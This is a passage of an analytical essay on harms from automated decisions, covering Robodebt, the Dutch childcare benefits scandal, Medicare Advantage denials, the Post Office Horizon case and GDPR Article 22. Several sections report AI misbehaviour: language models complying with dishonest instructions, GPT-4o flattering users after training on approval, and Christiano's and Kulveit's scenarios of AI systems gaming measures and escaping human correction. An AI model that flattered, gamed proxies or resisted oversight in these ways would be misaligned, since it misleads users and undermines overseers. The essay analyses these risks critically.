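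Machines can also make it easier for people to ask for something they would not do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people earned more for reporting higher rolls of a die. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12% to 16% were honest when they set a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. People who gave the machine explicit rules cheated less than those who set a goal, perhaps because writing a rule meant spelling out the lie.

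The researchers also gave instructions to people and language models. The people usually refused to follow fully dishonest instructions, even though they stood to gain, while the language models mostly complied. An official who wants staff to do something improper has to find someone willing, and that obstacle may be smaller with software.

These experiments are about cheating, which is itself deceptive. Participants faced no penalty whichever way they reported, so the experiments cannot show that the loss of accountability caused the dishonesty. But they suggest that a vague goal lets people get a result they would be ashamed to ask for plainly. A minister who asks for a sum of money and leaves the method to the software may be in a similar position without intending anything dishonest.

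An organisation also has less reason to be careful if the public blames it less for what its software does. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies in which people read about a company that discriminated against women in hiring. Participants were less outraged if an algorithm had made the choices than if a person had, and less likely to hold the company responsible or legally liable. This seems to be mainly because people do not think of an algorithm as prejudiced. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality.

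*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) found, in a laboratory experiment with real payoffs, that decision-makers who caused harm escaped punishment more easily if they had delegated to a machine rather than a person. But *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) found no such protection in two survey experiments about judges advised by an algorithm. Blame did not shift as predicted, whether the judge followed the advice or rejected it. One possible explanation is that a judge remains visibly in charge, while a hiring algorithm seems to have replaced the person who would have been blamed. If so, an organisation gains most protection when no individual's name is attached to the decision. This is a guess based on studies with different designs, all of which measured reactions to invented or artificial situations.

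### When whole institutions stop depending on people

The tenant's problem could in principle spread from one decision to everything an institution does. Two well-known works describe how, though both are forecasts based on argument rather than measurement.

The first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Trial and error therefore works much better for goals that are easy to measure, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap.

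He applies this to institutions that rely on measures as stand-ins for what people want. A police force might aim to reduce reported crime and increase people's sense of security. At first these measures improve because the police prevent crimes. Eventually, he predicts, the easiest way to improve them further will be to suppress complaints and hide failures. For a while, people will notice these problems and correct the measures. As the systems become more complicated, though, people will have to leave the corrections to other systems, which also optimize for something measurable. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

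OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o resembles the early stage of this process, though nothing equivalent to the later stages has happened yet. The company trained the model to score well on a measure of user approval, and the model began to flatter users. OpenAI corrected the problem within days.

Christiano's scenario involves much manipulation, so it is not a clear case of harm without deception. But nobody has to intend the manipulation. A system rewarded when complaints fall may learn by trial and error to suppress them, and whether that counts as deception depends on whether the definition requires intent.

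*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, focuses more on why institutions serve people. They do so partly because of voting and the law, but also because they need people's cooperation. A government needs workers to tax and soldiers who will obey, and a company needs staff and customers. Because people can refuse to cooperate, those in charge have a reason to treat them tolerably well. That reason weakens if AI systems take over most of the work, which can happen through ordinary competition and cost-cutting, without a hostile AI or any single breakthrough. The losses can also reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need workers may use their wealth to influence the government, which then has less reason to protect people as consumers or voters.

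A benefits agency illustrates the argument on a small scale. An agency that needs 500 clerks to cut off payments has to keep 500 people willing to do it, and some of them may object, delay or talk to a journalist. Replacing the clerks with software removes this check, even if the minister only meant to save money on salaries.

Oil-rich countries offer the closest thing to historical evidence, because their governments can fund themselves without collecting much tax from their citizens. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) analysed 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over a much longer period and found that they did not generally become more authoritarian as they came to rely on oil and minerals. The link between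 needing people's taxes and serving them is therefore less certain than the forecast requires. But even an oil state needs soldiers and officials, so it still depends on people more than the states Kulveit and colleagues have in mind.

Critics can point out that companies and governments have long chased misleading targets, and that people have usually noticed and adjusted them. Christiano accepts this for the near future, so the disagreement is about whether people will keep understanding the systems well enough to correct them. Robodebt gives some reason for concern, since the government kept using a very simple calculation for more than two years after outsiders had publicly explained its fault. Nobody with the power to stop the scheme would act, and greater complexity could only make that problem worse.

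People would also keep their votes and property, and AI advisers that follow their instructions could warn them if they were losing influence. This seems to be the strongest objection, since it requires only the kind of AI that developers are already trying to build. *What failure looks like* partly answers it. Investors may still own companies on paper while advisers falsely persuade them that they are having an effect, and a country that slows down to keep control may fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. The first problem arises only if the advisers are unreliable, but the second could happen even with perfectly honest ones, so preventing it depends largely on whether countries can agree to slow down together.

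*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they take uninterrupted technological progress for granted. Rapid progress since both forecasts appeared has made that assumption more reasonable. But it does not establish the second half of the argument, that institutions will stop serving people once they no longer need them.

Christiano suggested on the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated most work to billions of AI systems, they may have no other way to do it, and the systems could stop them from taking the work back. A housing agency that has dismissed its investigators faces a mild version of the first problem, because it cannot return to manual decisions until it has hired and trained new investigators.

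Parts of the argument can be tested now. If institutions listen to people partly because they need them, agencies that automate should become less responsive to complaints from the public and objections from staff. Researchers could compare how often these complaints and objections changed an agency's policy before and after it automated, using similar agencies that kept their staff as a control.

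## Why wrong decisions are not put right

A wrong decision usually stays in force until someone proves it wrong, and that job tends to fall to the person it harmed. Many people never try, and those who do may face an official or a court that already treats the computer's output as proof.

### What a fraud flag proves

A fraud score can classify most claimants correctly and still be wrong about most of those it flags, because honest claimants usually far outnumber cheats. In an invented example, 2% of a benefit's 100,000 claimants cheat, and the score flags 80% of the cheats and 5% of the honest claimants. It therefore flags 1,600 cheats and 4,900 honest people.

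| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Honest claimants | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

About three in four flags (4,900 of 6,500) are false positives, so a flagged person has only about a 25% chance of being a cheat. But the score sorts 94.7% of all claimants correctly, so its vendor could truthfully advertise an accuracy of almost 95%. An official who hears that figure may mistake it for the chance that a flagged person is a cheat.

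The flag is still useful for deciding whom to investigate, since 25% of flagged people are committing fraud, compared with 2% of people overall. But it is a poor reason to stop a payment. If an investigator then applied a second test, as accurate as the score and independent of it, the test would pick out 1,280 of the flagged cheats and 245 of the flagged honest people, so 84% of those accusations would be right. This improvement depends on the second test being independent, and an official who rereads the records that produced the score gains no new evidence.

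The share of flags that are right also depends on how common fraud is. If 20% of claimants cheated, four in five flags would be right. An agency that believes fraud is widespread will therefore trust its flags. To find out whether that belief is true, it would have to investigate a random sample of all claims, not just the flagged ones.

### The Dutch childcare benefits case

Dutch parents who pay for a nursery or registered childminder can claim a benefit that covers much of the cost. The tax authority pays it in advance and settles the amount later. In 2013, after newspapers reported that a gang had defrauded the benefits system, politicians demanded stricter checks, and the authority began using a risk score.

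Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the score worked. The software learned from past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. It then scored new applications and changes, and passed the highest-scoring ones to an official for a manual check. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The official saw that the score was high but not why, so had no specific suspicion to check. The Dutch data protection authority later found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

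The score selected only some of the families. A separate fraud team investigated childcare agencies and stopped benefits for an agency's customers as a group. In 2014 it did this to about 300 families who used one agency in Eindhoven. The compensation figures don't distinguish between families selected by the score and other families, so they can't show how much of the harm began with software.

Once an official had opened a case, the parents had to prove that they were entitled to the money, and a small gap in the proof could cost them all of it. For example, if childcare cost €11,000 a year, the benefit covered €10,000, and the parents had proof of paying only €900 of the remaining €1,000, the authority would reclaim the full €10,000. It treated a missing signature the same way. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros, and the authority refused affordable payment plans to parents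 it accused of intent or gross negligence.

Parents could appeal, but for years this did little good. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, held that the law required full repayment and left no room to consider whether the amount was proportionate. A parent could show a judge that the fault was trivial and still lose. The share of appeals that succeed, *s* in the formula for lasting errors, was close to zero for these families, so more appeals would not have helped them. The court changed its interpretation in October 2019. In 2021, after reviewing its own rulings, it concluded that it had kept to its strict interpretation for too long.

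A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. Around 69,500 parents had applied for redress when registration closed at the end of 2023, according to the Dutch government's website for official publications. A ministerial letter published by the Dutch parliament puts the average payment at €40,400 and says that officials had assessed all the applications by the end of 2025, except those of some parents who were hard to reach.

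About 60% of recognised victims received the minimum of €30,000 and the rest received more, according to answers given to the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). The government had paid out over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025. Dividing that sum by the average payment gives roughly 42,000 recognised parents, about six in ten of those who applied. Families that used every scheme except the one for additional damage received an average of about €117,500 in money and support, according to another document from Officiële Bekendmakingen.

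Compensation for additional damage, such as a lost home or business, is still unfinished. By 1 March 2026, 1,069 parents had chosen MijnHerstel, one of the routes to it, according to a government letter published on 1848, a website of political documents. In the letter, the government acknowledges that it had changed the routes so often that some parents waited for a better one. Another 286 parents applied in April and May, after the 31 March deadline, according to Officiële Bekendmakingen. Officials will weigh the interests involved before deciding whether to consider a late claim.

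Officials did conceal information. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority's benefits service, advised that it had wronged the Eindhoven families and should compensate them. Managers did not follow her advice, and parliament did not see her memo until 2020. Palmen later became a state secretary and in that role signed the progress report on compensation that the Dutch Ministry of Finance (2026) published in February.

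If her managers had been open about the memo, those families would probably have received compensation years earlier. But the authority defended the rule on full repayment in open court and judges upheld it in published rulings, so most of the harm would have happened even without any deception.

### What an appeal costs

The Dutch parents lost because the courts accepted the rule. More often, a wrong decision survives because nobody appeals against it.

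An appeal takes time and often money, so people have to decide whether it is worth making. Suppose an insurer refuses to pay a $600 bill and an appeal would cost the patient $200 in lost wages and fees for records. If the insurer gives no reasons, she might guess she has a one in five chance of winning. The appeal would bring in $120 on average, so she gives up. If the insurer tells her it found no scan on file, and she has the scan, she might put her chances at four in five, and the appeal would bring in $480 on average.

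Someone appealing a decision that came without reasons has to guess which facts are in dispute and document every one that might be. Robodebt, for example, made people disprove debts that its notices did not explain. An agency that gives no reasons can therefore receive fewer appeals, even though everyone still has the right to appeal.

Even people who win an appeal may have to appeal again. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026), a US group that helps patients, cites a nursing-home operator who had to help residents appeal up to 12 times to continue their stays. They won every time. A resident with a 10% chance of giving up before each appeal would have a 28% chance of getting through all 12.

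### Appeals against US insurers

The best recent figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage plans. These private plans now cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the US public insurance for older and disabled people. They require prior authorisation for many services, which means the insurer must agree before it will pay. The figures do not separate decisions by people from decisions that software influenced.

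*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the US health research organisation KFF, found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the denials, leaving about 3.6 million unchallenged. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

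The US health department's inspector general looked more closely at care after a hospital stay. The table combines KFF's overall figures with the inspector general's, which come from HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* (2026).

| Service | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
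|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed against in 2025. This looks lower than earlier figures, but the analysis covers only non-urgent requests to six insurers and weights them by enrolment, so it does not show that the rate fell.

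The 80.7% reversal rate covers only denials that were appealed, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. It therefore can't be taken as the error rate for all denials. If every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld one was right, the 2024 figures imply that between 9% and 98% of all denials were wrong. The lower figure assumes that every unchallenged denial was right (11.5% appealed × 80.7% reversed), and the higher figure assumes that every unchallenged denial was wrong.

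A reversal does not always mean that the insurer made a mistake. The original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. KFF also points out that if an insurer upholds its denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there would hurt the plan's public quality rating. The insurer may therefore prefer to give in to the few people who appeal.

HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* avoids selection bias by using a random sample of 250 denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Experts examined the sample and estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In the same year, insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials that people appealed.

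The sample also suggests that wronged patients appeal more often than others. If 13% of the 4.1 million denials in 2024 were wrong, there were 533,000 wrong denials. Insurers reversed about 380,000 denials on appeal, so appeals could have corrected up to 71% of the errors. This is the most favourable reading, because it applies a 2019 estimate to 2024 and counts every reversal as a corrected error. Even so, the share of wronged people who appeal (*a* in the formula for lasting errors) could be far above 11.5%, the share of all denials that people challenge.

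A successful appeal also does not undo all the harm. Patients whose insurer at first refused care after a hospital stay waited an average of five to six days longer for that care, and many owed a daily charge for the hospital bed while they waited.

Since 1 January 2026, insurers have had to give specific reasons for each denial, according to California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six-Year High*. If a lack of specific reasons had been keeping people from appealing, the share of denials appealed should rise in the 2026 figures. If it stays near 11.5%, other obstacles, such as illness or the wait for a decision, probably matter more.

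### The claims against UnitedHealth

UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, is defending a lawsuit over software called nH Predict, which its subsidiary naviHealth uses to estimate how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His family says the insurer stopped paying for his care after about 19 days because of the algorithm, and that the family then paid for almost a year of care until he died.

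The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from the lawsuit. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026), a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry explains that the figure is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed, so it has the same weakness as the 80.7% figure. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and that the company knew this.

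UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) explains that the surviving claims are for breach of contract, because the company's insurance documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would decide. The court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the software works and what savings the company expected, but not the software's data, rules or source code. No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027, according to the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026).

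The inspector general found that naviHealth handled half of the requests for admission to a nursing facility in the June 2024 review and denied 14% of them. Insurers reversed 97% of the denials that patients appealed. Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth's insurance arm had denied 1.4% of such requests in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed them. Both figures concern admissions, while Lokken's family is suing over the end of a stay. The company told the Senate staff that nH Predict did not decide admissions.

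The Senate staff also obtained emails from a UnitedHealth working group that wanted to use machine learning to "flag" denials likely to lead to an appeal. The group said it aimed to make the correct decision early, which would benefit patients if it applied to everyone. The Senate staff suspected that the group was targeting people likely to appeal rather than wrong denials in general. An insurer that did this would have fewer decisions reversed, but patients too ill or discouraged to appeal would be no better off. The emails show that the group discussed the idea, but not that the company carried it out.

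### The presumption that computers work

An insurance appeal usually depends on medical facts that the patient's doctor can supply. The dispute is much harder when the computer record is itself the evidence against someone. Between 1984 and 2000, anyone relying on such a record in an English criminal court had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament then repealed this rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act, as speakers recalled in the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, had argued that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by data entry mistakes.

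Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). *The presumption that computers are reliable*, in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, explains that in principle a defendant needs little evidence to rebut the presumption. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the computer record is reliable. But someone without access to the computer system is unlikely to have even that little evidence, as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out.

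Subpostmasters, who run local Post Office branches as independent businesses, began using the Post Office's Horizon software for their accounts around 2000. Their contracts made them repay losses caused by carelessness or error, but the Post Office treated them as liable for almost any shortfall that Horizon showed.

One Horizon fault came to light at Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015. A subpostmaster was transferring £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch when her screen appeared to freeze. She pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, which left her accounts £24,000 short although no money was missing. She had entered the right amount, and the error was not obvious from the accounts. The Law Commission had not allowed for such a fault in its reasoning.

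The Post Office also investigated and prosecuted people itself. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports more than 900 wrongful prosecutions. One defendant, Seema Misra, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant, after being convicted of stealing about £74,000. She had challenged Horizon at her trial, but her expert witness could not get all the data he wanted. In December 2019, in a civil case brought by about 550 subpostmasters, a High Court judge found that Horizon's errors could have caused shortfalls like hers. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

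It is unclear how much the legal presumption that computers are reliable contributed. A journalist who has covered the case for years writes in Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* that, to his knowledge, nobody ever cited it in a subpostmaster's case. He adds that critics say it effectively reverses the burden of proof. Even if nobody cited it, the presumption may have led lawyers and judges to expect the defendant to explain what was wrong with the computer. In that case, abolishing it would help future defendants only if they could also get the system's records.

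### Attempts to change the rule

The British government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. In March 2026 the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti proposed to abolish it. Under her proposal, as published by Parallel Parliament, a court could have admitted computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. The Conservative front bench supported the change.

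Governments have resisted such changes because almost all criminal cases now involve some computer evidence. A minister made this argument in 2024, and Baroness Kidron quoted it in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*. If prosecutors had to prove the reliability of every phone record, trials could take much longer. Chakrabarti's wording partly met this objection, because most such records would go unchallenged. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, added that France, Germany and India have stricter rules and their criminal courts still function.

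Chakrabarti withdrew the proposal on 10 March 2026. The minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure, and campaigners agreed to work with her on them. In the same debate, Kidron asked how someone harmed by a computer fault could make a case without proper access to the system. The new rules will matter most if they give people in that position a way to make their case.

Old cases are still open. In March, Lord Beamish told the Lords that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, the accounting software some branches used before Horizon (Parallel Parliament). One of the people convicted has died, and her elderly husband is still waiting for a result. The benefits department separately prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's help. Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026)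 reported in July that campaigners were angry at how slowly the department was reviewing those cases.

### What the Post Office withheld

Deception explains more of the harm here than in the Dutch case. In July 2013 the barrister Simon Clarke advised the Post Office that an engineer from Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier, had known of bugs but left them out of his evidence for prosecutions. Clarke said this put the Post Office in breach of its duty to disclose evidence that might help defendants. Those convicted did not learn of the advice until 2020. The Post Office also denied for years that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely, although they could. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or disclose its problems.

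Much of the harm from the Post Office prosecutions depended on concealment. If the Post Office had disclosed everything it knew, defence lawyers would have had the evidence to rebut the presumption that the computer system was working properly, and many prosecutions would have collapsed or never begun. People already in prison could have appealed years earlier.

Even if the Post Office had been honest, Horizon would still have produced false shortfalls, and subpostmasters would still have had contracts under which the Post Office demanded repayment. The Post Office could not have disclosed a bug that neither it nor Fujitsu had found, so a defendant whose loss came from such a bug would have had no evidence of it to show the court.

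### One error in every case

Human mistakes tend to be scattered. One clerk may misread a form or refuse too many claims while the clerk at the next desk does neither. But a software fault affects everyone whose case has the feature that triggers it, and if many organisations use the same software, applying to another one may not help.

The following example uses invented numbers. Ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants, and 1,000 qualified people apply to all ten.

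| | Ten employers judge independently | All ten use the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | About 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with at least one wrongful rejection | About 651 | 100 |
| People whom all ten wrongly reject | Almost certainly none | 100 |

The number of errors is the same in both cases. Under the shared model, 900 people suffer none, but the other 100 cannot get any of these jobs. An audit of any one employer would show a 10% error rate in either case, so it would not reveal the difference.

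Researchers have measured how close real systems come to the right-hand column. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) compared how often several models all failed the same person with how often this would happen if their errors were independent. Training the models on the same data reliably made shared failures more common, while building them on the same underlying model had less consistent effects. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems that recognise speech, facial expressions and the mood of a text. All the available systems failed on some of the same inputs, more often than chance would predict. When one company improved its system, the improvement seldom fixed those failures.

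Language models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched about a third of the time. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. A job applicant could therefore get much the same judgement from employers that had bought competing products.

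None of these studies followed real job seekers from one employer to the next, so they do not show how many people a shared model shuts out. Employers who share a prejudice will reject the same people even without software, so the right comparison for a shared model is with those employers rather than with ten who decide independently.

Uniform errors are easier to find and fix than unrelated ones. If the same software fault affects 1,000 people and 1% of them appeal, one of those ten appeals could expose the fault and lead the agency to correct all 1,000 decisions. Ten appeals against 1,000 unrelated human mistakes could correct ten decisions at most. An agency can also search its records for everyone a software fault affected, as Michigan did when it reviewed its computer's fraud findings, but it has no such way to find the people affected by a tired clerk's mistakes.

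A successful appeal can help other people affected by the same fault only if somebody looks beyond the individual case, which Australia's benefits department failed to do with Robodebt. A rule could require an agency that loses an appeal to check whether the same fault affected other people, and to reopen their cases without waiting for them to complain.

Fixing the software or the rule is also much quicker than repairing the damage. The Dutch Council of State ended automatic full repayment with its rulings in October 2019. The government then took until the end of 2025 to assess the families' applications, because each family had lost something different.

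## What the law requires when a machine decides or recommends

In European data protection law, an organisation's duties depend largely on whether a person took a meaningful part in the decision. In Australia the main question is whether parliament authorised a computer to make the decision, and in the United States it is whether the person affected had a fair chance to contest it. None of these rules requires proof of deception, so they can apply to harm that no one intended.

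### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Under Article 22, an organisation may not subject someone to an automated decision if three conditions all hold:

1. There is a decision about the person.
2. The decision is based solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about someone.
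3. The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way, as when a website automatically refuses a credit application.

The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. It must then let the person get a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. It must also tell people that it decides automatically and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

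A German case tested what counts as a decision. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a company that scores people's creditworthiness. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that lenders made the actual decisions. But lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates a score, so neither company would have given OQ an explanation.

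In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that calculating a credit score can count as a decision. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, companies could get around Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another formally make the decision. The CJEU also held that an organisation can break Article 22's ban even if the person affected never invokes it.

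The ruling applies when a score plays a "determining role", but the court did not say how often a bank must follow the score before its role counts as determining. The rate of agreement would be an ambiguous measure anyway. If a bank refuses 98 of 100 low-scoring applicants, its staff may never look at the files, or they may review them carefully and find that the score is usually right. A regulator would have to examine how the staff handle the files.

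Carney argues that scores used only to select people for investigation should not give anyone an individual right of appeal, because human investigators also have to choose which cases to examine first. He still wants regulators to check such tools for bias. His argument works if an investigation does little harm to an honest person. But in the Dutch childcare case, a parent under investigation could lose the whole benefit over a missing signature, so being selected was already serious.

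### Uber's drivers

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and passenger ratings. It suspended some accounts after flagging drivers for taking needless detours to raise the fare, or for accepting trips without meaning to complete them. It also suspended drivers with low ratings and, according to the Dutch data protection authority, removed some of them permanently. Drivers with blocked accounts could not earn money through Uber.

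More than 170 French Uber drivers turned to a human rights group, which complained to the French regulator, CNIL, in 2020. The case went to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters is in Amsterdam. In August 2026 the authority fined Uber €824.99 million. CNIL's summary, *Automated decisions* (2026), gives the reason as the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The Dutch authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site.

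Uber disputes much of this. According to Reuters' report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling), the company says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivation. It also says its policies include human review and a chance to dispute a suspension. A later review would not by itself rebut the authority's finding, because Article 22 also covers the automatic suspension, and the driver has lost income by the time anyone looks at the case.

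Uber calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out other years and suspensions for suspected fraud, and the authority has not published a total. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4%.

Uber has appealed, and is still contesting two earlier fines that arose from the same drivers' complaints. According to an analysis cited by PPC Land, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or were under challenge. The decision came six years after the complaint and gave the drivers no compensation. A Swiss digital-rights group is preparing a class action on their behalf.

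A full explanation of the software would have helped some drivers dispute a suspension sooner, but the software would still have blocked the same accounts.

### When a reviewer takes the decision outside the rules

A company in Uber's position could avoid the ban by having an employee make a real decision about each account, but it could also be tempted to hire someone who approves everything. In draft guidance from March 2025, the Dutch authority said that such automatic approval does not count, and that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software and use it when warranted. To enforce this, a regulator has to find out what happened inside the company, and it may receive few complaints that prompt it to investigate. According to PPC Land, almost 40% of Dutch residents in the authority's own survey did not know they could insist on human intervention.

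Genuine human involvement also leaves a gap in protection, because it takes the decision outside Article 22 even though reviewers often miss a system's errors. For example, since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has required safeguards only for significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The organisation must tell people about such a decision, let them respond to it and challenge it, and have a person step in if they ask.

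Samiul Huq points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026) that these safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influenced the outcome. Suppose software advises an official to refuse a claim, and the official reads the file but trusts the software on the decisive point. The claimant keeps any ordinary right of appeal but cannot use Article 22C. Under Article 22A, anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. This makes a purely nominal review harder to defend, but the safeguards still do not apply when a conscientious reviewer makes the wrong decision.

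Huq's proposed remedy is a duty that English judges developed long before AI. A decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it, as Lord Diplock explained in a 1970s case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its selective grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to go ahead with a plan to replace them. The council had little time to select pupils for the coming year, and the minister thought its decision unreasonable, partly because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. But he had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers' help, and the House of Lords ruled against him.

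Huq argues that officials who rely on an AI recommendation should have to examine the case and also find out whether the system suits the decision and how reliable it is. The more they rely on the system, the more they should know about it. For example, a benefits officer might read a self-employed claimant's whole file without knowing that nobody had tested the software on self-employed people.

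The existing duty to inquire is not very demanding. Courts mostly let the public authority decide how much to inquire, and step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this is enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq replies that the present test can adapt, because a decision that relies heavily on a system may be irrational if the official knows nothing about how reliable the system is.

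A 2020 ruling gives some support to Huq's argument, which no court has to accept. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*, the Court of Appeal held that a police force had breached its statutory equality duty because it had never checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. That duty is separate from the one in Tameside, but the court expected a public body to investigate the software itself. Both duties are weak in practice because someone must learn about the software and take the authority to court. The Tameside duty also does not apply to private companies such as banks and Uber.

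### The EU AI Act's delayed duties

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers part of this gap. Its duties for high-risk systems apply whether software or a person makes the final decision. These systems include many that assess people for public benefits, credit or jobs.

Under Article 14, companies that supply high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them. A reviewer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects someone, Article 86 gives them the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even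 if an official made the decision.

These are better requirements than a signature, but an organisation could meet them on paper without knowing what share of errors its reviewers catch. Awareness of automation bias is weak protection by itself, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

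The European Commission also proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. According to PPC Land, the proposed text would turn the individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions, and clarify that they may do so even where a person could have made the decision.

### Australia's unfinished framework

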